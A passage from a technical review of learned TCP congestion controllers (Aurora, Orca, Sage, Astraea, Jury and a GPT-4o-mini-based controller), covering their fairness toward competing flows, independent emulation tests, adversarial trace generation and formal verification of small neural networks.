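If the network outputs $\mu = 0$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the formula gives A an adjustment of −0.4 and B an adjustment of 0.4. Jury scales these down, so in one 30-millisecond interval A's window shrinks by about 1% and B's grows by 1%.

This mechanism should work outside the training range for two reasons. First, the share is a ratio, so a flow with 90% of a 10 Gbps link gets the same estimate as a flow with 90% of a 10 Mbps link. Second, the formula is not learned. As long as $\delta$ is positive, the larger of two flows with the same $\mu$ and $\delta$ always gets the lower adjustment, even if the network's values for $\mu$ and $\delta$ are poor. Poor values might leave the link idle or fill the buffer, but they would not favour the larger flow.

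The guarantee depends on an estimate that assumes the link is full and the other flows hold their rates steady while one flow tests its own. In practice, all flows change their rates at once, so Jury averages its measurements and limits extreme values to reduce the error. A flow cannot estimate its share while its rate is constant, because $a - 1$ is then zero. Jury therefore usually replaces an adjustment close to zero with a full-size step up or down, picked at random. The correction also weakens as the number of flows grows. The adjustments of flows with 90% and 10% of a link differ by $1.6\,\delta$, but those of flows with 3% and 1% differ by only $0.04\,\delta$.

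To compare Jury with other learned controllers, Tian and colleagues first retrained those that use reinforcement learning under the same conditions, on links of 20 to 100 Mbps with base RTTs of 10 to 60 milliseconds. They ran three flows of each controller on 60 emulated links, with speeds of up to 400 Mbps, one-way delays of up to 75 milliseconds and random loss of up to 0.3%. Jury had the highest average Jain's index, 0.94, and its 5th percentile was 0.82. Three flows would score about 0.82 with 53, 31 and 16% of a link, so Jury still shared unevenly in its worst cases. In another test, 20 flows competed, half with an RTT of 30 milliseconds and half with 90. The two groups averaged 10.3 and 11.1 Mbps per flow.

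Jury's reward is modelled on Vivace's and, like Pareto's, has no term that compares flows. Tian and colleagues found that this reward made training more stable, but they credit the fixed formula with most of the fairness. The formula helps only when competing flows use it too. In their tests, a Jury flow took less bandwidth than a competing Cubic flow, but they say this isn't guaranteed under other conditions.

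### Changing one part of Aurora at a time

None of these designs isolates the effect of a fairness term. *Fair-Aurora*, a course report from May 2026, tries to do so by changing only one component of Aurora. It uses a simple Python simulator and trains each version with one random seed, so small differences between its results mean little.

One version subtracts a penalty from Aurora's reward when the flow's throughput exceeds its estimated fair share. Another keeps the reward but adds two inputs, an estimate of the number of competing flows and the flow's share of the estimated capacity. A third raises the weight on packet loss from the original 2,000. Each modified flow ran alone on the link for 50 steps before an unmodified Aurora flow joined. The best setting of each version also competed with Cubic in separate runs.

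| Version of Aurora | Jain's index with unmodified Aurora | Modified / unmodified flow (Mbps) | Throughput as a multiple of Cubic's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.901 | – | 9.5 |
| Fair-share penalty, weight 0.5 | 0.806 | 2.6 / 0.9 | – |
| Fair-share penalty, weight 1 | 0.854 | 2.4 / 1.2 | – |
| Fair-share penalty, weight 2 | 0.876 | 2.3 / 1.3 | 13.0 |
| Fair-share penalty, weight 5 | 0.638 | 3.1 / 0.4 | – |
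| Extra inputs | 0.863 | 2.3 / 1.2 | 11.4 |
| Loss weight 4,000 | 0.820 | 2.5 / 1.1 | – |
| Loss weight 8,000 | 0.873 | 1.3 / 2.2 | 5.2 |
| Loss weight 16,000 | 0.832 | 1.1 / 2.4 | – |

Two unmodified Auroras shared the link more evenly than any mixed pair. This does not prove that the modifications failed, because identical flows tend to back off in the same way, and the table has no result for two modified flows together. Jain's index also doesn't show which flow got the larger share. The index is almost the same for the penalty of weight 2 and the loss weight of 8,000, but the modified flow got the larger share with the penalty and the smaller share with the loss weight.

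The report calls the poor results at the highest settings *over-penalisation*, meaning that a stronger incentive to be fair makes the outcome less fair. With the fair-share penalty at weight 5, the modified flow took nearly eight times as much bandwidth as its competitor. The report suggests that the flow learned to speed up while it was alone and then keep its share, but does not test this. Because only one model was trained, the result could also be due to the random seed. With the loss weight at 16,000, the modified flow instead gave up too much bandwidth. The report attributes both results to the same mechanism, which is hard to accept because the modified flow gained in one case and lost in the other.

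The penalty may have done so little good because its formula estimates the link's capacity from the flow's own sending rate. If a flow loses few packets, the estimate is close to that rate, and with two flows the "fair share" comes out at about half of it. The penalty then applies to about half of the flow's throughput, whether the flow has 90% of the link or 10%. The added term is therefore misspecified too, because it penalizes throughput and barely measures fairness.

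Against Cubic, the fair-share penalty made the imbalance worse, raising Aurora's throughput from 9.5 to 13.0 times Cubic's, while the stronger loss penalty reduced it to 5.2 times. A loss penalty makes sense as a remedy because a flow that reacts strongly to losses leaves room for Cubic. But the ratios exaggerate how much throughput Aurora took from Cubic. The average harm to Cubic was 0.24 from unmodified Aurora and 0.12 from the version with the loss weight of 8,000. These averages imply that Cubic alone reached only about half a megabit per second on links where Aurora got around three, probably because Cubic treats random loss on the simulated links as congestion. Much of the gap would then exist even if the two never shared a link.

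*Fair-Aurora* also reports a failed attempt to reproduce a fairness index below 0.5 for two Aurora flows, a result it attributes to Liao and colleagues. Two flows cannot score below 0.5, and the experiment in the Astraea paper had three. Two Aurora flows shared bandwidth fairly well on simulated links similar to those in Aurora's training, but three shared it very poorly at 80 Mbps, more than ten times the fastest speed in that training. Part of Aurora's unfairness in the Astraea paper may therefore come from a failure to generalise, although the two studies also differ in their buffers, number of flows and realism.

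### Reward, observations and training conditions as separate causes

The comparison in the Jury paper also offers evidence about training conditions, though Tian and colleagues do not pursue it. They retrained the other controllers with 2 to 10 competing flows, some of them copies of the same controller and some Cubic. On a 100 Mbps link with a 1 BDP buffer, the retrained Aurora took less bandwidth than Cubic. In tests by Liao and colleagues on a similar link, the original Aurora took at least ten times as much as Cubic. If Tian and colleagues kept Aurora's reward, as they appear to have done, the new training conditions stopped Aurora from crowding out Cubic, even though the reward had no fairness term.

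*Internet Congestion Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* warned that an Aurora trained against TCP might learn to cause losses so that TCP would back off. The retrained version showed no sign of benefiting from this behavior in one test against Cubic, but that does not rule it out in other settings. The retraining also moved Aurora to much faster links, so the presence of competitors was not the only change.

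Orca's result supports the same conclusion. Its reward leaves out other flows, but after the same retraining its average Jain's index was 0.91, close to Jury's 0.94. Orca's Cubic component probably contributed to its fairness, and it shared bandwidth poorly on links with random loss.

Of the three possible causes of unfairness, training with only one flow has the strongest evidence behind it. Pareto became fair when a second flow was added to its training, with the reward unchanged. The evidence that observations matter is mainly that Astraea could not converge when it was retrained without its throughput inputs. In *Fair-Aurora*, extra inputs did not help Aurora against Cubic, but that version was trained with Aurora's original reward, which did not encourage using them to share bandwidth.

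No one has measured the effect of a fairness term separately. But Pareto and Jury share bandwidth well among their own copies without one, so the lack of a fairness term cannot fully explain unfairness. A direct test would train Astraea three times with the same flows, links and inputs: once with its full reward, once with the fairness weight set to zero, and once with each flow rewarded only for its own throughput, delay and loss.

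## Independent tests of trained controllers on emulated networks

Most of the people who retrained controllers to make them fairer were testing their own designs. A group at the University of Sussex instead tested other designers' controllers as released, running them over emulated links in conditions the designers had not chosen. Because the group did not modify the controllers, its results cannot isolate a cause as a retraining experiment can. They do show which faults the released versions have, and several of these faults appear in ordinary settings, such as two flows on one link.

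### How the Sussex group ran its tests

Giacomoni and Parisis (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Congestion Control*, evaluated Aurora and Orca, two controllers whose rewards leave out other flows. Aurora flows filled the link and left very little bandwidth for competing flows, whether those ran Aurora or TCP. Giacomoni (2023), in a slide deck on the same work with the same title, reports that with small buffers Orca retransmitted up to a thousand times as many packets as Cubic.

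In a larger study in 2025, Mazilu and colleagues left out Aurora, which had already performed very badly, and tested Orca, Sage and Astraea using the neural networks their designers had published. They compared these with Vivace, Cubic and BBRv3.

Most of the tests used a 100 Mbps bottleneck with a buffer of 0.2, 1 or 4 BDP. On a path with a base RTT of 100 milliseconds, these buffers can add at most 20, 100 and 400 milliseconds of delay. The buffer treated all flows alike and dropped arriving packets when it was full. In a typical test, one flow ran for 2,000 base RTTs, another joined after 500, and the researchers compared their goodput over the last 500. The flows had plenty of time to settle, since 2,000 base RTTs take 40 seconds on a 20-millisecond path and 400 seconds on a 200-millisecond one. The researchers usually report a *goodput ratio*, the slower flow's goodput divided by the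 faster one's.

Some of the differences between controllers could come from their software. Sage's designers released it only as a prebuilt Linux kernel, which would not run on the Sussex machine. The researchers therefore ran it in a virtual machine and checked that the other controllers behaved the same way inside it as outside. Vivace has two implementations that behave very differently. The researchers used the one that runs as an ordinary program, because the kernel version gave inconsistent results.

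The 2025 tests of Orca used different hardware but matched the earlier ones in all but one set, where Orca shared small buffers more evenly than before.

### Sharing among flows of the same kind

With a buffer of 1 BDP and equal RTTs, one of two Orca flows always got more than twice as much bandwidth as the other. The split was more even with smaller and larger buffers, but it was more even than Cubic's only at some RTTs with the 4 BDP buffer. A user would notice a two-to-one split, yet its Jain's index is 0.9, so this result is compatible with the average index of 0.91 that Tian and colleagues measured for their retrained Orca.

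Orca's designers argued that it would share fairly because its reward balances throughput against delay and because Cubic runs underneath. The recorded windows suggest that this combination does not work as intended. The neural network periodically rescaled Cubic's window, which produced a series of spikes. With an RTT of 80 milliseconds and a buffer of 1 BDP, the two windows kept oscillating around an unequal split.

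Sage shared bandwidth well in most settings with equal RTTs, though slowly, and in one test it took 110 seconds to reach an even split. It became less fair and more erratic with the 0.2 BDP buffer, which was smaller than any it was trained on. Astraea was the fairest controller at RTTs up to 140 milliseconds, the top of its training range. Its reward includes terms for both fairness and stability, but only stability carried over to a 200-millisecond path. When four Astraea flows shared that path, their rates settled quickly and then hardly varied, but the flow that had started first kept far more than its share.

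Two flows with different base RTTs are a harder test, because with most controllers the flow on the shorter path adjusts more often. The researchers kept one flow's RTT at 20 milliseconds and set the other's to as much as 200. With Vivace, the short-path flow dominated at every buffer size. Orca was fairer than Cubic with the smallest buffer once the longer RTT reached 60 milliseconds, but with larger buffers it was persistently unfair, and more so as the difference between the RTTs grew. Sage was fairer than Cubic up to about 100 milliseconds and less fair beyond that. None of its training recordings had flows with different RTTs, and few of the controllers in those recordings handle such flows well.

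Astraea shared bandwidth almost equally throughout, even when one flow had an RTT of 160 to 200 milliseconds. Mazilu and colleagues credit its fairness term, which ignores RTT, and its fixed interval between decisions, which lets flows on long and short paths adjust equally often. Astraea shares well when one flow is outside the training range but badly when both are. This may be because a flow inside the range does enough of the adjusting for both, though the study does not test this.

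The researchers also built a path with three bottlenecks in a row. One long flow crossed all three, and a separate short flow crossed each. There are two common ideas of a fair result here. Under *max-min fairness*, every flow gets 50 Mbps. *Proportional fairness* maximises the sum of the logarithms of the rates, as Remy's reward does for throughput. If the long flow's rate is $x$, that sum is

$$\ln x + 3\ln(100 - x),$$

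which is highest at $x = 25$. The long flow then gets 25 Mbps and each short flow gets 75. This carries more traffic in total, because every megabit the long flow gives up makes room for three others.

None of the learned controllers had trained on such a path. Cubic and BBRv3 came close to proportional fairness with every buffer size, and so did Astraea, but only at RTTs in its training range. Vivace's long flow got much less than 25 Mbps. Sage's long flow got more bandwidth than the short flows with the two larger buffers and short RTTs. Orca's long flow got less than its proportional share with the smallest buffer and close to an equal share with the largest, at least on short paths.

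Mazilu and colleagues credit Astraea's result to the fairness term in its reward. But that term penalises any difference between flows' throughputs, so it would favour 50 Mbps for every flow. A likelier explanation is the contract between rate and delay that Agarwal and colleagues later recovered from the trained network. Under that contract, the long flow settles at a lower rate than the short flows because it waits in three queues and so measures more delay.

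This mechanism seems to go too far with six bottlenecks. In *Evaluating Learning Congestion control Schemes for LEO Constellations* (Mazilu, Valentine and Parisis, 2025), Astraea's long flow got hardly any bandwidth once the base RTT exceeded 80 milliseconds. The researchers suggest that six queues raised the flow's total delay well beyond any in Astraea's training.

The hand-designed controllers also shared bandwidth unevenly in some tests. Losses are rare with a 4 BDP buffer, so Cubic flows took a long time to reach equal rates. When their base RTTs differed, one Cubic flow often got about twice as much bandwidth as the other. Two BBRv3 flows with equal RTTs and a 4 BDP buffer also split the bandwidth unevenly, because the later flow sometimes ended its start-up phase too early and underestimated the link's bandwidth from then on. With a 1 BDP buffer and different RTTs, the BBRv3 flow on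 the longer path starved the other. An uneven split between learned controllers therefore does not by itself show that their reward is faulty.

Most of the controllers did well on the quantities their rewards measure directly. Four flows on a 20-millisecond path used nearly all of the link's capacity, except when they ran Orca with the smallest buffer and lost many packets. With larger buffers, Sage and Astraea kept queues much shorter than Cubic or BBRv3 did. They would have looked like clear improvements in an evaluation of only total throughput and average delay.

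### Competition with Cubic

Mazilu and colleagues ran each controller beside a Cubic flow to test its compatibility with existing traffic. They count a controller as TCP-friendly even if it gives up the whole link. The table shows the results for a path with a base RTT of 100 milliseconds.

| Controller beside one Cubic flow | Buffer of 0.2 BDP | Buffer of 1 BDP | Buffer of 4 BDP |
|---|---|---|---|
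| Orca | Dominates | Even split if Cubic started first; Orca dominates if it did | Gets almost nothing if Cubic started first; swings around an even split if Orca did |
| Sage | Gives up most of the link, slowly | Gives up the link | Gives up the link |
| Astraea | Shares fairly evenly | Gives up most of the link | Gives up most of the link |
| Vivace | Gets much less than Cubic | Gets much less than Cubic | Gets much less than Cubic |
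| BBRv3 | Dominates | Dominates | Reaches an even split |

With the smallest buffer, Orca dominated Cubic at every RTT tested. In another test, on a 30-millisecond path, several Cubic flows joined after Orca had started, and Orca got close to 100 times the throughput of the average Cubic flow. At that ratio, with five Cubic flows, for example, Orca would get about 95 Mbps and each Cubic flow just under 1 Mbps.

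A buffer of 0.2 BDP overflows often. Cubic cuts its window each time, but Orca's neural network can reverse the cut. Orca's reward also does little to discourage delay, because a full buffer lengthens the round trip by only 20% and the reward ignores delay up to a set margin. The remaining restraint is the loss penalty, but the retransmission counts in Giacomoni's slides show that it had little effect.

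With larger buffers, the outcome depended on which flow started first. Orca uses two baselines, the highest throughput and the lowest delay it has measured so far. An Orca flow that starts on an empty link measures the true values of both, but one that joins a link already full of Cubic traffic never does.

Suppose Cubic keeps a 4 BDP buffer full on a 100 Mbps path with a base RTT of 100 milliseconds, so that every round trip takes 500. An Orca flow joins and gets 5 Mbps. As far as it can measure, 5 Mbps is the highest possible throughput and 500 milliseconds the lowest possible delay. With no loss, its reward is

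$$\frac{5/500}{5/500} = 1,$$

the maximum. An Orca flow that had previously had the link to itself would score the same situation as

$$\frac{5/500}{100/100} = 0.01.$$

The deployed controller acts on the same two baselines, although it doesn't calculate this reward. The new flow therefore stays near its low starting rate, while the established flow tries to return to its earlier rate.

At 1 BDP, the established Orca flow kept nearly the whole link when Cubic arrived. Its reward favours this, so the fault looks like objective misspecification. The learned newcomer's failure comes from its observations. Even if its reward had valued equal shares, it could not have detected that the link was faster than 5 Mbps or that queueing caused 400 of its 500 milliseconds of delay.

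Astraea gave up bandwidth to Cubic as the queue grew, and gave up more on longer paths. Cubic took almost all the bandwidth on paths above 140 milliseconds with a 1 BDP buffer, and above 60 milliseconds with a 4 BDP buffer. Mazilu and colleagues attribute this to the latency penalty in Astraea's reward. With a 0.2 BDP buffer, delay can hardly rise, and Astraea behaved more like a loss-based controller. At that buffer size it sometimes took much more than its share, getting at least ten times the bandwidth of the average Cubic flow when it competed with several on the 30-millisecond path.

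Like the TCP-naive controller that Sivaraman and colleagues tested, Astraea probably gives up bandwidth to Cubic because it trained only with copies of itself, which slow down too. The latency penalty does not fully explain this behaviour, because Cubic fills the buffer in any case, so the delay is about the same whether Astraea holds half the link or none of it. Total throughput is the same too. Only the fairness term changes much, and it makes the even split score 0.01 higher, so the reward slightly favours keeping half the link.

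Vivace also yielded to a single Cubic flow, whichever started first. One Cubic flow fills the buffer only occasionally. The rest of the time, Vivace's RTT falls and its utility rises when it lowers its rate, so it keeps lowering it.

Sage's yielding to Cubic is the most surprising, because part of its reward scores how evenly a flow shares with Cubic. Its designers had published a test in which it shared evenly, and Mazilu and colleagues reproduced that result in the same setting. In other tests, with buffers of 1 and 4 BDP, Sage gave most of the link to Cubic, sometimes after starting with most of it. Sage's reward included sharing and these buffers were within its training range, so neither a missing objective nor unfamiliar conditions alone can explain the result. The researchers point to the delay-sensitive controllers among those Sage learned from as an explanation. Offline training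 may also have contributed, since Sage never ran against Cubic during training and so could not learn from what happened when it gave up bandwidth.

Sage, by contrast, took a larger multiple of the average Cubic flow's goodput as the number of Cubic flows grew. Its designers' plots for three and seven Cubic flows had shown the same trend, but without an explanation. Mazilu and colleagues conjecture that training with only two Cubic flows taught Sage to send more aggressively as competition increased. With the smallest buffer, Sage's goodput ranged from equal to the average Cubic flow's to 100 times as high.

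### When the path itself changes

Another test used a single flow. Every ten seconds, the emulator drew a new bandwidth between 1 and 100 Mbps and a new base RTT between 20 and 200 milliseconds. Each run lasted 300 seconds, and Mazilu and colleagues repeated it 50 times with the same sequence of changes for every controller. Cubic used the largest share of the available bandwidth, with BBRv3 slightly behind. Every learned controller did worse than both. Astraea used less than half of the available bandwidth, and Sage had the lowest average.

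The researchers trace much of the problem with Orca and Astraea to the lowest RTT measured so far, which both controllers use as the baseline for delay. Suppose a flow has recorded a minimum of 40 milliseconds when a route change raises the base RTT to 120. The queue is empty, but the current RTT is three times the minimum, just as it would be if 80 milliseconds of queueing had built up on the old path. The controller therefore slows down. On the old path, that would have drained the queue and brought the RTT back to 40, but on the new one the RTT stays at 120, so the controller continues to measure severe congestion however little it sends.

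In Astraea's training, the base RTT never changed during a run, so a high ratio of RTT to minimum RTT always meant a queue. The controller therefore had no chance to learn when that ratio misleads. Dividing by the minimum was sensible under those conditions because it makes delays on short and long paths comparable.

A later experiment by the group, reported in *An Experimental Study of Congestion Control in LEO Satellite Networks*, shows the effect clearly. Mazilu, Valentine and colleagues changed the path every 15 seconds to imitate a connection through low-orbit satellites. In the run they plot, Astraea used all the bandwidth until 135 seconds, while the base RTT was at its lowest. After that, every new path had a higher base RTT than the recorded minimum, and Astraea's rate collapsed.

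BBRv3 also relies on the lowest RTT, but discards its estimate after ten seconds. In the satellite tests it too slowed down after a sharp increase in RTT, for about 12 seconds in one case, and then recovered. Giving a learned controller a shorter memory would not fully fix the problem. If a flow discards the true minimum while other flows keep a queue in the buffer, it will count the queueing delay as part of the path's own delay, as Orca does when it joins a full link. BBR guards against this by periodically cutting its window for a short time, which lets the queue drain.

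The stale minimum probably isn't the whole explanation. When Mazilu and colleagues kept the base RTT at 100 milliseconds and varied the bandwidth and random loss instead, Orca, Sage and Astraea did only slightly better. The added loss complicates the comparison, but many of the bandwidths were also below 40 Mbps, the bottom of Astraea's training range. Evidence for the stale minimum is stronger in the 2025 satellite study, which drew bandwidths from 50 to 100 Mbps and base RTTs from 10 to 100 milliseconds. Nearly all of those values were within Astraea's training ranges, yet it used less than half of the available bandwidth. When the same study moved two pairs of flows onto one link and then separated them, apparently without changing any flow's base RTT, Astraea took up the freed capacity faster than any other controller.

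Sage often failed to respond to random changes in bandwidth because its training recordings included only changes by a few fixed multiples. Vivace adapts slowly on long paths because it tests each new rate for about one round trip and limits how fast its rate can grow. Its designers had reported that it outperformed its rivals in a similar experiment, but with RTTs of only 10 to 100 milliseconds.

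Such changes happen on satellite links, whose length varies as the satellites move, and a Starlink terminal reconfigures its connection every 15 seconds. Mazilu and colleagues measured how much of the capacity a single flow used on six emulated satellite routes between cities such as San Diego, New York and Shanghai. BBRv3 used 90 to 92%, Vivace 84 to 89%, Astraea 44 to 79% and Cubic 44 to 95%. Cubic did worse than Astraea on the two routes with the most interruptions because it treated the packets lost in each interruption as a sign of congestion. LeoCC, a variant of BBR that discards its estimates when a helper program reports a change of path, used about 94% on every route. None of these studies tried the same reset on Astraea, which would directly test the diagnosis.

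### Random loss

The ranking changed under random loss of 0 to 5%. Cubic's sending rate collapsed. On a 50 Mbps path with a 100 ms RTT, a full window is about 417 packets, and at 2.5% loss about ten of them are lost every round trip, so Cubic keeps cutting its window and never gets near the link's capacity. BBRv3's rate also collapsed, because it stops probing for more bandwidth once losses exceed 2%. The rates of Orca, Sage and Astraea did not collapse, and Vivace did better than all three, although its designers had tested it with at most 1% loss.

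This helps on a poor wireless link, but it is probably also what makes Orca so damaging in a small buffer. A controller that has learned to disregard losses from interference will also disregard some losses from a full buffer, because it cannot tell them apart. Zarchy and colleagues had proved that tolerance of random loss conflicts with friendliness to TCP, and Orca is an example.

### Why the designers' tests missed these faults

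The Sussex tests required no unusual equipment. Tests with two flows, three buffer sizes and one change of RTT would have exposed most of the faults before publication. Mazilu and colleagues argue that the designers' experiments were too narrow, and their examples support this.

The evaluations had other weaknesses besides their reliance on single flows. Orca's designers tried several combinations of bandwidth and delay to show that it keeps queues short, but only one when testing its friendliness to TCP. Orca can take most of the bandwidth from Cubic or yield most of it, depending on the buffer size, so a single setting could have supported almost any conclusion. Sage's even split with Cubic came from a single setting too. Orca's designers also sent single flows across continents without establishing whether those flows met any congestion. Giacomoni adds that published plots often omit the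 buffer size, so readers cannot tell whether higher throughput comes from better control or just a fuller buffer.

Astraea's designers, by contrast, did test several flows together. When Mazilu and colleagues ran four Astraea flows on a 100 Mbps link with an RTT of 20 milliseconds, well within the training range, the rates settled quickly but some flows got less than a fair share. The researchers suspect that Astraea's designers got better results because of the fair queueing in its published configuration files. With fair queueing, the router keeps a separate queue for each flow and serves the queues in turn, so a flow that sends too much only lengthens its own queue.

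The 2025 satellite study shows how thoroughly fair queueing can hide a controller's behaviour. In an ordinary queue, two Vivace flows with different RTTs shared the link less evenly than any other pair in the study. They split it far more evenly when Mazilu and colleagues switched on fair queueing. BBRv3 improved in the same way, but Sage remained somewhat unfair, so fair queueing does not equalise every pair of flows.

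The Sussex researchers say they cannot be certain that fair queueing produced Astraea's published results. The configuration file shows the settings in the released software, but Liao and colleagues may have used others for the paper. They describe the queueing policy of their emulated link as a user option, which doesn't show which policy they chose. If fair queueing had also been on throughout training, the router would have kept the flows nearly equal and the controller would have learned very little from the fairness term. But Astraea shares an ordinary queue well at most RTTs in its range, so it seems unlikely that fair queueing was on throughout training. The doubt is therefore more about how well Astraea shares than about whether it learned to share at all.

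The Sussex tests are also limited, because they mostly involve two to five long transfers over clean, artificial links, while real links carry a changing mixture of short and long flows. They show that a fault exists under stated conditions but do not measure how often an Internet user would meet those conditions. The researchers warn that their explanations of a neural network's behaviour are plausible interpretations, since nobody can inspect its rule directly as they can with Cubic's. The explanation based on the lowest RTT is among the best supported, because it predicts when the rate will collapse and recover.

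### Language models as controllers

A recent approach replaces the numerical reward with written instructions. *CCA Reimagined* (Qin, Wang and Shangguan, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, to set the congestion window in a network simulator. The designers ran these tests themselves, so unlike the Sussex studies, they are not independent. In the more general of two versions, the program sends the model recent values of the window, RTT, throughput and retransmissions about every 800 acknowledgements. The model's instructions are to keep throughput high and delay low, avoid crowding out other flows, and recover quickly if its own flow is being starved.

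A single flow achieved throughput close to Cubic's with much less delay. Three flows that all used the model were unstable at first and then converged to nearly equal rates. But when one BBR flow competed with two of the model's flows on a link whose bandwidth followed a recording from a New York subway train, BBR took 66% of the bandwidth and the other two got 22% and 11%. An earlier version, which could act only while no packets were being lost, also yielded bandwidth to NewReno.

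Qin and colleagues examined the model's inputs and found that a drop in the link's capacity and the arrival of a new competitor produce nearly identical statistics. In both cases, the RTT rises and throughput falls. Slowing down is right if the link has become slower, but if a BBR flow has arrived, slowing down gives up bandwidth to it. The model was explicitly instructed to be fair but lacked the information it needed to do so.

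The researchers then told the model to raise its window sharply whenever other flows seemed to be suppressing it. On the subway trace, BBR's share fell to 50% and the other two rose to 27% and 22%, while the average RTT increased by less than a millisecond. The instruction makes the model act as if a competitor is present. This helped the model compete with BBR in these runs, but if the link has become slower, the extra packets only lengthen the queue.

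## Adversarial testing and formal verification

Mazilu and colleagues chose their test conditions by hand, so a controller could still fail in conditions nobody thought to try. Researchers have automated the search for such failures in two ways. Adversarial testing uses a program to look for network conditions that make a given controller perform badly. Formal verification uses a solver, which either proves that a controller meets a stated requirement for every input in some range or finds an input for which it doesn't.

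### Training an adversary

*Robustifying network protocols with adversarial examples* (Gilad, Jay and colleagues, 2019) looked for conditions in which a protocol does badly even though good performance is possible, since any controller performs badly on a link that carries almost nothing. *CC-Fuzz* (Ray and Seshan, 2022) used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the most damaging conditions found so far. It found a bug that made BBR stall permanently, and rediscovered a known attack on TCP that needs only a low rate of traffic. *AdvNet* (2026) applied an automatic search to 27 controllers that run inside an operating system's kernel, and found unnoticed bugs in Linux.

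*CCLab* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares learned controllers with hand-designed ones. The controller under test runs unmodified over an emulated link. At each step, an adversary trained by reinforcement learning receives measurements of the connection and sets the link's bandwidth for the next step.

The obvious reward for the adversary is the negative of the controller's own reward, but in a preliminary test this made the results hard to compare. The adversary mostly lengthened the queue for the learned controllers, whereas BBR and Vegas used less of the link but also kept shorter queues. A controller that does both may simply have moved along the usual trade-off between utilisation and delay. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the adversary's reward to

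$$-U_t - P_t,$$

where $U_t$ is the share of the available bandwidth that the controller uses. The penalty $P_t$ applies whenever the recent queueing delay is below the controller's normal average. The adversary now scores well only if it lowers utilisation without also shortening the queue.

With no other limits, the adversary made the bandwidth jump between 1 and 96 Mbps from one step to the next, which would hurt any controller and reveal little. Chen and colleagues capped the average change at 48 Mbps per step and generated random baseline traces under the same cap. The cap rules out constant full swings but still allows very erratic traces, since independent random draws between 1 and 96 Mbps differ by only about 32 Mbps on average.

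### Learned controllers under attack

Chen and colleagues trained one adversary against each of six controllers, kept the most damaging trace from each, and ran all six controllers on all six traces. Besides Orca, Cubic and Vegas, they tested Canopy, a version of Orca that uses formal verification during training. The other two, both hand-designed, were Illinois, which responds to both loss and delay, and TCP LP, which is for low-priority transfers. The table shows the percentage of available bandwidth each controller used.

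| Controller | Random traces | Trace built against it | Worst of the six traces | Largest fall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy | 89.7 | 82.7 | 82.7 | 7 |
| Orca | 95.6 | 85.5 | 83.5 | 12 |
| Vegas | 65.2 | 48.4 | 48.4 | 17 |
| Illinois | 98.7 | 83.6 | 80.3 | 18 |
| Cubic | 94.5 | 86.8 | 75.7 | 19 |
| TCP LP | 85.6 | 75.4 | 56.0 | 30 |

The two learned controllers, Orca and Canopy, had the smallest falls in performance. This is the strongest evidence so far that learned controllers can withstand difficult conditions better than hand-designed ones. Both run Cubic underneath, so their advantage over Cubic presumably comes from the neural network.

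The ranking depends partly on which traces are included. Cubic lost 8 points on the trace built against it, and Orca lost 10 on the trace built against Orca. But Cubic lost 19 points on the trace built against Vegas, so the adversary targeting Cubic failed to find a much worse trace. The adversaries targeting Orca and Canopy may have failed to find worse traces too. On the trace built against Orca, Cubic used 95.4% of the bandwidth and kept a shorter queue than Orca.

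Chen and colleagues found that the learned controllers adjust their windows less smoothly than the hand-designed ones, so smoothness does not explain why they did better. On the trace built against Canopy, the windows of Orca and Canopy changed by at least six times as much per step as those of any hand-designed controller. In the plots, Orca's window rises and falls with the bandwidth, while Cubic's follows it only loosely. Chen and colleagues conclude that the learned controllers are more robust because they respond faster.

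In the trace built against TCP LP, the bandwidth repeatedly rose and fell, and each fall left more packets in the queue. Once the delay passed a threshold, TCP LP cut its window sharply, and the next cycle began before it had recovered. Orca used 93% of the bandwidth on the same trace. But TCP LP is designed to give way when a queue forms, which partly explains its poor results.

In a separate test, the adversary corrupted the controller's reading of the lowest RTT instead of changing the link. When the reading could be wrong by up to 50%, utilisation fell by 15 points for BBR, 11 for Vegas, 8 for Orca and 3 for Canopy. With errors of up to 5%, BBR lost about 5 points and the others less than one. Halving the reading also halves BBR's estimate of the BDP. Orca's neural network has other inputs, which may be why its utilisation fell less.

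Chen and colleagues then trained Orca further with the hard traces included. Each time the trace changed, the program picked a hard one with a probability of 20%. On the trace built against Orca, utilisation rose from 85.49% to 91.66%, and the average queueing delay fell from 62 to 58 milliseconds. The paper doesn't make clear whether that trace was also in the training set.

The gain depended heavily on the proportion of hard traces in the mixture. At 80%, the retrained Orca used 90% of the bandwidth on the hard trace but only 34% on the random traces. At 20%, the paper gives two different figures for utilisation on random traces, 94.65% and 90.82%, so the loss of utilisation under ordinary conditions is uncertain.

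All these tests kept the link's delay fixed, so they do not cover the failures under changing RTT that Mazilu and colleagues found. They also measured only utilisation and queueing delay, not the effect on other flows. Large, rapid window changes help a flow adapt to a changing link, but on a shared link they may also take bandwidth from flows that react more slowly. Retraining did not address this because it kept Orca's reward, which does not account for other flows. Chen and colleagues mention fairness as a possible target for future adversaries, which would need only a different reward. HarmGen, a tool used on BBR, already searches for harm to competing flows.

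### Checking every input in a range

An adversary can find a failure but cannot prove that there are none. For a small neural network, a solver sometimes can. Suppose a controller has one input, the queueing delay $q$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\,2q), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,4q-2), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2 - 0.75.$$

The window grows when the output $y$ is positive, and it must not grow when $q$ is 0.75 or more. No set of tests can cover the infinitely many values in that range. But each neuron outputs either zero or a weighted sum, so the network's output consists of a few straight lines. Between 0.75 and 1, both neurons are active and $y = 1.25 - 2q$, which is never above −0.25, so the requirement holds throughout the range. If the range started at 0.5, the solver would return $q = 0.5$ as a counterexample, because $y$ is 0.25 there.

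In *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) applied this kind of check to Aurora with a tool they built called whiRL. The solver could not handle the smooth curves in Aurora's neurons, so they replaced these with functions like the ones above and retrained the network. Their results apply to this retrained variant, which earned a similar reward to the original.

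One requirement concerned a link with a very small buffer, where packets are lost before a queue can form. If latency stays within 1% of its minimum but at most half of the packets arrive, Aurora should slow down. Within seconds, the solver found a history of high, fluctuating losses for which Aurora did not change its rate.

To check behaviour over time, whiRL links several copies of the network, one for each successive decision. Each copy's input is the previous copy's history, shifted by one interval, plus a new measurement. Eliyahu and colleagues checked whether Aurora always eventually speeds up when there is no loss and latency stays near its minimum. The solver found a case in which Aurora kept slowing down until it reached its lowest possible rate and stayed there. They also checked whether Aurora always eventually slows down under persistent heavy loss. The solver found no violation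 in sequences of up to eight decisions, but timed out on longer ones.

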